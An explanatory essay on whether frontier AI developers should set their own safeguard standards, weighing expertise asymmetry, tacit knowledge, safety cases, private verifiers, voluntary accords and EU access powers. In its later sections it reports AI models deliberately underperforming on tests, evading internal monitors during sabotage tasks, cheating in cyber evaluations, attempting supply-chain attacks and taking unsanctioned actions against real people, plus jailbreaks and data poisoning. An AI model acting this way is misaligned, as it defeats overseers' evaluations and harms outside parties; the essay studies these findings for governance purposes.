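# Should AI developers set their own safeguard standards because they know their models best? The expertise asymmetry argument

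## The claim that developers should set the standards

Supporters of the expertise asymmetry argument hold that the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models should decide what safeguards those models need, because they understand the models far better than any regulator does. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A safeguard standard specifies which safeguards a developer must have, or how well they must work, so that others can judge the developer against it.

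Nuclear, aviation and medicines regulators also oversee firms that know their own products better than any official does, and each has had to decide how much to learn itself and how much to leave to the firm. European Union law already requires frontier AI developers to manage the risks of their models, while the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises from the companies.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the argument bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. He said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries" for AI because, as Futurism quoted him, "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible". He added that nobody in government could get it right. Hetzner reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* that Schmidt also feared early government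 rules would be too restrictive. Schmidt preferred an agreement among the key players not to race to the bottom.

By October 2023, Schmidt had shifted his position and was telling an audience that governments would need to lead with regulation, though he thought they would find it hard to anticipate every misuse (Harvard Gazette, 2023). In December 2024 he told ABC News that "Government has a role" and that "the technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions", a view he credited to the late Henry Kissinger, his co-author on a book about AI. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, did not report that he had withdrawn his claim about who understands the technology. Someone can think both that outsiders understand AI poorly and that insiders should not decide alone, so an argument from the first opinion to developer control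 needs further steps.

### The argument in steps

With those steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier developers know their own models, and the ways those models can fail, better than anyone else does.
2. Developers cannot pass this knowledge on well enough for an outsider to use it as they would.
3. The knowledge changes too fast for outsiders to catch up by their own efforts.
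4. Whoever knows most about a hazard should set the standard for controlling it.
5. Therefore frontier developers should set the safeguard standards for their own models.

Premises 2 and 3 address the possibility that the developer's lead in knowledge is temporary. If a regulator could get that knowledge by asking for it, or learn it within a year or two, the regulator would soon have an equal claim to set the standard.

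The claim depends largely on what kind of knowledge developers have. In an information asymmetry, one party holds facts that the other lacks, such as test results or incident records, and disclosure could close the gap. Disclosure alone does not close an expertise asymmetry, in which one party has skill and judgement that the other lacks. A regulator might receive every test result and still fail to notice that the testers had prompted the model clumsily and so underestimated its abilities. Some of this expertise is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words.

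In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the governance researchers Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) think it likely that developers have significantly better access to both information and expertise than regulators do. They add that some tacit knowledge may be difficult to convey even where the law requires companies to share information. This is much more guarded than Schmidt's "no way". It also leaves open the possibility that a regulator can hire people who already have the skill. In-house expertise, meaning the technical staff, tools and data a regulator controls, does not depend on anyone's ability to write down their know-how. So the claim that knowledge cannot reach outsiders holds only if both disclosure and hiring fail.

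Premise 4 is about who ought to have authority, so no measurement of anyone's knowledge can establish it. The other premises describe developers and regulators, and evidence could show them to be false. A haulage company knows its lorries' brakes better than the police do, but nobody concludes that it should set the speed limit. Most people would still let the company decide how to maintain the brakes. Whether knowing more gives someone the right to decide seems to depend on the decision, and the phrase "set the standard" covers at least three different decisions.

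### Three tasks inside one word

Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Someone has to specify the safeguards. And someone has to judge whether those safeguards suffice.

An illustration by Buhl and colleagues shows the differences. They imagine a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use. Risk counts as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The safeguards include training with human feedback and an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. The evidence includes tests of dangerous capabilities, a report from external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how far users might improve the model after release. The researchers offer this only as a sketch and do not claim that a case built on it would be sound.

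At the one-in-ten-million threshold, the expected toll from an event that kills 1,000 people is one ten-thousandth of a death per year, the same as from a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of killing one person. A developer's engineers can estimate such probabilities, but their familiarity with the model gives them no special standing to decide how low the probabilities should be, whether the public should treat the two risks alike, or how much benefit would justify either.

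The developer's knowledge matters most in specifying the safeguards. Its staff know how the model responds to further training, what the monitoring system misses, and how many harmless requests a stricter filter would block. But some of the relevant expertise is outside the company. Before Google DeepMind released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, it consulted more than thirty outside experts in biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights, as the Berkeley law professor Gadinis recounts in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026).

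Judging whether the safeguards suffice takes independence as well as technical skill. A company that has spent heavily on a model and sees rivals close behind has a reason to find its own safeguards adequate. Its staff may be best able to spot a flaw but also have the most to lose from finding one.

### Who holds which version

Schmidt's position in May 2023 was that developers should handle all three tasks. The best argument for this is that the people who ran the tests would write the standard and could revise it whenever the model changed. Some history supports his position. Gadinis points out that every major lab now publishes a safety framework, a policy naming the capabilities that would stop a launch, and that Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. He even says that the European Union's AI Act copied, almost intact, the regime that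 companies had already built. If that is right, companies have shown that they can specify workable practices. But a legislature made those practices binding, so the example gives less support to the idea that companies should have the last word.

Not all developers ask to make the final decision on standards. In June 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that safety frameworks should come through democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise and other stakeholders, according to Fortune (2026).

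A milder view is that developers should propose and a regulator should judge. The usual tool is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Some countries regulate nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways this way, and the regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence.

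Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules, under which the regulator might name the tests or training techniques that every developer must use. With rules, the regulator has to specify adequate practices, and may do so badly because it lacks information, resources and AI expertise. With safety cases, the developer has to specify them, which the researchers consider efficient because developers tend to have more of all three. This argument also relies on developers' superior knowledge, but uses it only to justify letting them choose the safeguards, while the regulator still decides whether those safeguards are adequate. This is a form of delegation, which means letting the regulated firm, or people it employs, make or check a decision that the regulator could have made.

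The same comparison also identifies drawbacks to this arrangement. Reviewers rely on judgement, so they may sometimes accept an inadequate safety case. Safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for third parties to check the reviewers' work. Regulators who no longer need to specify adequate practices may also rely more on industry for information and develop less expertise of their own. This last drawback is awkward for the expertise argument. A regulator that lets developers specify practices because it knows too little may continue to know too little as a result, and the premise that developers know best would then be true partly because people had acted on it.

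Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases and learning from them. Regulators would not have the power to block a release at this stage. Buhl and colleagues find that neither rules nor safety cases are clearly better in the abstract. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly think they do.

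Dean Ball, a policy researcher, shares these doubts about government but would put private bodies in charge rather than developers or regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee several such bodies, which would compete to certify that frontier developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models.

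Schmidt treated officials' ignorance as a reason to leave the companies alone, but Ball considers it dangerous. He argues that officials who know much less than the firms they regulate find it hard not to defer to them, so the firms' interests shape the rules even when nobody is corrupt. He also complains that agencies adopt new technology slowly, though overseeing AI will probably require using it, and that Congress may underfund even a popular agency. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, for example, has bipartisan support but runs on outdated computer systems. Ball adds that companies may hesitate to give sensitive data to a regulator that could use it against them.

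Ball deliberately leaves staff off that list. He accepts that fixed pay scales and slow recruitment may hamper agencies, but notes that the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced AI, had by most accounts hired able experts. This is a notable concession from an opponent of a central AI regulator. It suggests that governments can gain expertise by hiring people who have it, even if budgets and computers remain a problem.

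Legislators have taken up the idea of licensed private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives since July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain them, and a Connecticut law of the same year lets a state department approve up to five in a pilot scheme. The main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them, so a verifier could win business by being lenient, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. This objection would stand even if verifiers had all the expertise that Ball hopes for. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom, and his proposal includes measures against it. The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments of the risk.

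The three proposals divide the tasks like this:

| Proposal | Who decides acceptable risk | Who specifies safeguards | Who judges whether they suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide (Schmidt, May 2023) | Developers, by agreement among themselves | Developers | Developers |
| Safety cases in regulation (Buhl and colleagues) | Regulator or legislature | Developer | Regulator |
| Licensed private bodies (Ball) | Government, in outline, through the bodies it authorises | Developer, under the private body's technical standards | Private body |

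### Marking their own homework

The best-known reply to developer control came from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, five months after Schmidt's interview. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, that even they did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of, and that competition pushed them to build quickly. He therefore argued that countries should not rely on private firms "marking their own homework", as quoted in LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics*. A week later, at the close of an international summit on AI safety, Sunak announced that governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release, as reported in City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*.

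If developers do not fully understand their models either, they may still understand them better than anyone else does, but that partial understanding gives them a weaker claim to authority. The objection about competition applies even to a developer that understands its model perfectly.

But the homework metaphor assumes a teacher who knows the subject, and Schmidt disputed that government has that expertise. Sunak's answer was partly to build it and partly to claim that government already had some. LBC quotes him as saying that "only governments can properly assess the risks of national security". Governments may well know more than developers about those risks, since intelligence agencies know things about hostile states that an AI company does not.

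Events since then have weakened the claim that nobody in government could understand the technology. Gadinis notes that in 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards. This shows that outsiders can find important flaws, but it does not prove that officials could certify a model as safe, because finding a flaw is easier than showing that there are none.

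Sunak's reply was also limited in scope. He said his government would not "rush to regulate". He wanted to take testing out of the companies' hands, but for the time being he left them to choose their own safeguards.

### Who sets the standards in the United States now

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, begins from the position that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company undertakes to do four things:

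- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
- empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

Trump defended the accord with a version of the expertise argument, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Duball found no enforcement mechanism behind the pledges in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The signatories did leave room for lawmakers to codify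 the four steps later.

Critics quickly raised the question of motive. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted whether it was wise to trust self-policing so much and said it was crucial that the labs' intentions match the broader public interest. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that others found the accord's language vague and said the companies were already taking some of the steps.

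The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the White House's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026) reports the companies' new commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

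In a White House statement, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories commit to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". No outside author is named for these standards. The wording most naturally means that each company will write its own, though it could also allow a common set.

On that reading, the accord stays close to what Schmidt wanted in 2023 but adds an auditor. The companies specify the controls, and none of the four commitments sets an acceptable level of risk. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended" by the company. An auditor could therefore catch monitoring that had broken down, but might have no grounds to object to monitoring that worked as designed and was too weak. State law goes a little further on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required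 the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, though the companies still write the frameworks.

Gadinis had identified this gap twelve days before the signing, when he asked what standards AI auditors were supposed to use. His solution comes from accounting. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it like a club for about 25 years. In 2001 the board that writes the standards became independent of the industry that paid for it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has held a veto only over who sits on the board. Gadinis wants the same for AI, and his reason for keeping the board out of government has little to do with expertise. He argues that since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the president controls every federal agency except the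 Federal Reserve, and would control an AI regulator too. No such board exists for frontier AI, and under the December timetable a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have a minimum standard.

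## What developers know and do not know about their models

The argument's first premise is that developers know their own models best and know best how those models can fail. These are separate claims, because a company can know exactly how it built a model and still be surprised by what the model does. The evidence is better for the first claim.

### What building a model teaches

A developer chooses the training data, decides how to grade the model's answers during training, and watches the results. Its staff know which training runs failed, which test results went unpublished, and which safeguards they tried and dropped. After release, they can see what people ask the model to do. Outsiders see only parts of this, mostly in the documents companies publish with a new model.

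OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with what was then the company's most capable public model, gives some idea of how much a developer learns about its models. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from real conversations, choosing cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Nobody without the company's usage data could have written those tests. OpenAI also retired two older tests of prompt injection (instructions planted in a web page or file to hijack the model) because recent models scored at or near the maximum. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based its system for monitoring outside customers' use of Astra on one it first ran on its own staff's use.

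The same document covers Astra's training in three short paragraphs. They state that the data were diverse and filtered, and that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward), but include little else.

Much of this private knowledge consists of facts that a company could hand over, such as a list of its abandoned safeguards, whether or not the law obliges it to. Skill might also matter, and the system card's change log contains a small example. Nineteen days after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Someone who had run the tests many times might have sensed that a number looked wrong, but a reader of the published figures would have had little chance of spotting it. However, OpenAI published the wrong numbers despite having every advantage.

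### Know-how that does not fit on paper

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". His first example was riding a bicycle, since cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still be unable to recognise it before practising at the bedside. Teachers pass on such skills, but only because pupils work out for themselves what the instructions leave out.

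Polanyi thought that people can have a skill without understanding how it works. A cyclist, for example, may have "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how he stays upright. Polanyi also thought that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, which helps in training, although he thought such studies would always be incomplete.

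In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for this kind of knowledge in physics laboratories. He followed attempts to copy the TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later of five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with internal reports. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

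Nearly fifty years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the heavy capacitor held close to the electrode on a metal frame. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and the laser didn't work because the wire was too long.

This is good evidence for the developers' side. If physicists could not copy a device this simple from its documentation, a regulator should not expect to understand a frontier model by reading about it. But the laboratories with working lasers did not understand them very well either. One builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how they worked. One experienced laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely,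 which another laboratory found impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. So the experienced laboratory had passed on a much stricter standard than the device needed. AI developers could also misjudge which features of a safeguard matter, and set a standard that is too strict or too lax.

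Some of the scientists also withheld information. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. One scientist said that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Outsiders find it hard to distinguish withheld knowledge from knowledge that nobody can put into words, and a company with competitors has little reason to tell them which it is.

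*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American atomic bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Part of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. But Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project.

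American physicists underestimated how much practical skill it would take to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about three experienced people, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that even very large computer simulations had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as people retired.

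The two sociologists warn against overstating this. People can bring relevant skills from neighbouring fields, such as civil nuclear power, and there may be simpler routes to a crude weapon. In the Nth Country Experiment, which Nautilus describes, the American government's Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons to produce a credible design using only unclassified material. They designed a bomb, though only on paper.

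The distinction between designing and building matters for AI because nobody is proposing that a regulator build a second Astra. The laser and bomb studies show how hard it is to copy a device, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard it is to write requirements for one or find out whether it works. Tacit knowledge is also an odd reason to have developers write the standard, since their staff cannot write down what they cannot put into words. Their tacit skill would be more useful in applying the standard to particular cases or noticing when it needs revision.

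### Judging without building

Collins's later career suggests that judging may not require the ability to build. Collins, a sociologist, spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, and eventually found that he could discuss their work much as they did with each other. He could not do the experiments or the mathematics, as a review in American Scientist points out. In 2000 he had a heated technical argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. They disagreed about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the physicists enough about noise to justify building detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins had taken his side from a disaffected LIGO scientist, and Barish's reply may well have settled the matter, but Collins was still able to argue with him about the physics.

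Collins called this ability interactional expertise. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) describe it as the understanding of a field that someone can gain through immersion in its language, without taking part in its practice. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Talking to practitioners will not teach anyone to practise, but Collins and Evans think the resulting understanding can be as good as the practitioners' own "when it comes to making technical judgements".

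In its strongest form, the idea is that no test based on language alone could tell the two kinds of expert apart. Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They did not really believe it themselves when they ran a series of tests with blind people to find where it failed, and they were surprised when it held up. They also suspect that interactional expertise fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who do the work. They object when people use the term to justify a say in technical debates without separately showing that they have the expertise. A regulator that relied on interactional expertise would need to keep its staff in constant conversation with working engineers, perhaps by hiring some of them.

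Suppose a company builds a filter to catch requests for help with biological weapons. Making the filter work without blocking students' biology homework takes contributory expertise, and most of the people who have it for that model work at the company. Deciding whether the company's test results support its claims about the filter seems to need only interactional expertise. A thorough assessor will also want to attack the filter, however, which takes a different kind of contributory expertise. Professional red-teamers have this expertise, and they have often practised on several companies' models. Government testers can also draw on the state's knowledge of national security, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in 2024.

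Specifying safeguards is the harder case, but outsiders have made a start on it. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the safeguards of four leading models against dangerous misuse under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost of defeating them varied more than a hundredfold:

- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.
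- xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave way for under $300. In Grok's weakest area, the cost was $24.

Alongside these results, FAR.AI published a minimal standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that some developers already use in their products. The standard depended on the contributory expertise of the developers who invented those defences, but writing it only required recognising good work and comparing it across companies. Google and xAI surely knew their own models better than FAR.AI did, but their models still had weaker safeguards than their competitors'. AISI has begun similar work, and in October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

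Outsiders would probably do worse at setting detailed requirements. They would need knowledge of the particular model to set the exact sensitivity of a filter, whereas they would need knowledge of attacks to require that no attack costing less than, say, $10,000 should succeed.

The TEA laser had another feature that makes it a poor guide to some questions about AI safety. Everyone could see whether it worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins told Physics Today. He could not tell whether early gravitational-wave detectors worked, because the scientists were still arguing about that. A broken filter is as easy to see as a working laser, since the dangerous answer appears on the screen. Predicting whether a model will behave well in situations that nobody has tried is much harder, and developers have no agreed test for this either.

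### Where developers' own knowledge runs out

Engineers can inspect every one of a model's weights, but they cannot reliably read its reasoning from them. They therefore rely on the chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI has been fairly open about the weakness of this method. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors while carrying out assigned sabotage tasks.

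OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It also concludes that the field needs ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. The result about underperformance is the biggest problem for the first premise, because unpublished test results are among the most valuable things a developer knows. If a model can do badly on purpose without anyone noticing, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weak evidence that the model lacks them, even for the people who ran the test. However, the developer discovered this problem itself, using tools and access that most outsiders lack.

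Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI also added to its system card the caveat that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Buhl and colleagues made a related point in 2024 about future systems with more dangerous capabilities. They wrote that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems, and that this applies to the companies as much as to regulators.

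Outside testers keep finding faults. AISI's roughly 100 staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They do this without being told how companies train their top models. They needed about six hours to break through the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Academic groups have also found faults, including one in Italy that got a model to provide bomb-related instructions.

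The companies may already have known about some of these weaknesses, since a developer can know that a filter sometimes fails and release the model anyway. But companies respond to AISI's reports by trying to fix what it found, which suggests that the reports usually contain something new to them.

AISI's evaluation of Astra is a clearer case because OpenAI had already published its own findings on much the same question. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software to reach the people who rely on it. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, also reported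 that independent tests had revealed scope violations and gaps in monitoring.

Both results could be right. A model may behave better than its predecessor across thousands of ordinary coding tasks but worse in a particular kind of hacking exercise, perhaps partly because it can carry out attacks that earlier models could not. But a regulator with only OpenAI's figures would have judged the model too favourably, as OpenAI apparently did.

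Models have surprised outside testers as well. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the behaviour surprised the institute, which accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes AISI's disclosure as one of a growing number.

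OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Neither developers nor professional testers can reliably predict what AI models will do.

Test scores can also mislead whoever runs the test. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. The same month, it showed that models achieve more when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a tight limit can understate what a model can do. Developers and outside researchers sometimes learn more by working together. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported joint research suggesting that corrupting a model by planting material in its training data may be easier than people had believed.

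### Finding a fault and repairing it

Developers can fairly reply that they have to repair the faults outsiders find. An outsider can show that a commercial model gives dangerous answers, but only the company can retrain it. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described the routine to The New York Times: "They try to fix it, report something back to us".

OpenAI's account of Astra describes repairs deep in the training process that people who had only read about the model could not have made. The company added new training against jailbreaks and, to try to improve alignment, made changes ranging from the mix of data in early training to the grading of answers later on. It trained the model to be more cautious with users the company had flagged as potentially high risk. It also reruns old attacks to check that earlier fixes still hold. On one automated test, the rate at which the model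 resisted hidden instructions in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

This is a strong reason to let developers choose the repair, but a weaker reason to let them decide when it is good enough. A model trained against known attacks may learn to resist only those attacks, and OpenAI takes this risk seriously. In its tests against a fixed set of jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an automated attacker it had kept out of training. The same risk seems to justify an assessor who had no part in the repair and can try attacks the company has not thought of.

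A company may also fail to repair a fault that it could fix. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known type of attack for which a defence already existed. Google and xAI presumably employ people who could build those defences, so the weaknesses probably had more to do with the companies' priorities than with what they knew.

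## What information regulators can obtain

A legislature can require a developer to hand over its unpublished test results and incident records. The argument's second premise, that developers cannot pass their knowledge on, therefore depends on what a regulator would still not know after receiving them.

The table shows what outsiders can learn now or are legally entitled to learn. The US federal government has no column because its access formally depends on the companies' consent.

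| Information | The public | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour through an interface | Open to anyone after release | Can demand access | Same as the public |
| Weights and internals | Only for open-weight models | Can probably demand access | No access |
| Training data and methods | Brief summaries | Can demand documents | Same as the public |
| Internal test results | Whatever the developer publishes | Detailed report when a model goes on the market | Developer's own summaries |
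| Use inside the company | Whatever the developer publishes | General policy, with more on request | Confidential quarterly summaries |
| Incidents | Whatever the developer discloses | Reports of serious incidents | Reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |

### Access by invitation

Anyone with an account can question a released model and try to break its safeguards, but only in the version on sale, with its filters on. Testing a model before release, or with its safeguards off, usually requires the developer's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the US government's AI safety institute (formerly CAISI, now CAISSI) test their models since 2024, and other labs joined in May 2026. A Biden-era executive order had required frontier labs to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office (Loesel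 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

Testers can do much more with a model's weights than with a chat window. They can retrain the model to find out whether it has been underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's research on Astra showed that this can happen. They can also study the model's internal workings directly. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can do this work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their leading models secret.

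Companies guard their training methods just as closely. AISI has tested models usefully without this information, but not having it makes it harder to work out why a fault occurred or whether the next model will have the same fault. Outsiders also see only the internal test results that a company chooses to publish.

### What the European Union can demand

European law gives regulators access to most of this information, at least on paper. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. 高 (2026), in the Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists four powers that the Commission's AI Office has had since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines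 (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The Office is meant to ask for documents first, under Article 91. If these do not show whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the Office examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Act allows access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This seems broad enough to include weights, although Article 92 does not name them.

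The Office started with the milder power, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a journalist asked about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

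The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about a third of AISI's staff, although the European body has much stronger legal powers. A right to inspect a model is of limited use without people who know how to test it, so European regulators may now lack in-house expertise more than access.

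Developers that sign the Act's Code of Practice also have to send the Office some information without being asked. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined the Code alongside American state and federal proposals and laws as they stood in January 2026. A signatory that puts one of the most capable models on the market must submit a Model Report with detailed test results and a description of what the model can do. It must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the signatory has given the model more tools.

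But the developer judges whether a change is material. The Code also lets it define its own risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk. So the European Union obtains much of the evidence but leaves the developer considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable, and technical knowledge of the model matters least for that decision.

### Models that never leave the company

Companies often use their models internally, which is much harder for outsiders to see. Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders can learn about a released model without the developer's cooperation, because users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. They don't have these sources for a model that only employees use. Such a model may also be riskier, because companies sometimes give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal models change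 code or start training runs.

For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect European officials to receive only the company's high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents. Officials would not routinely receive a Model Report, because the Code ties those reports to placing a model on the market. But Kwon and Casper also note that one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that guide its interpretation) treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They think this would bring most internally used models within the Act. If they are right, a company might owe a Model Report for those models too, and officials could receive more information than the paper suggests.

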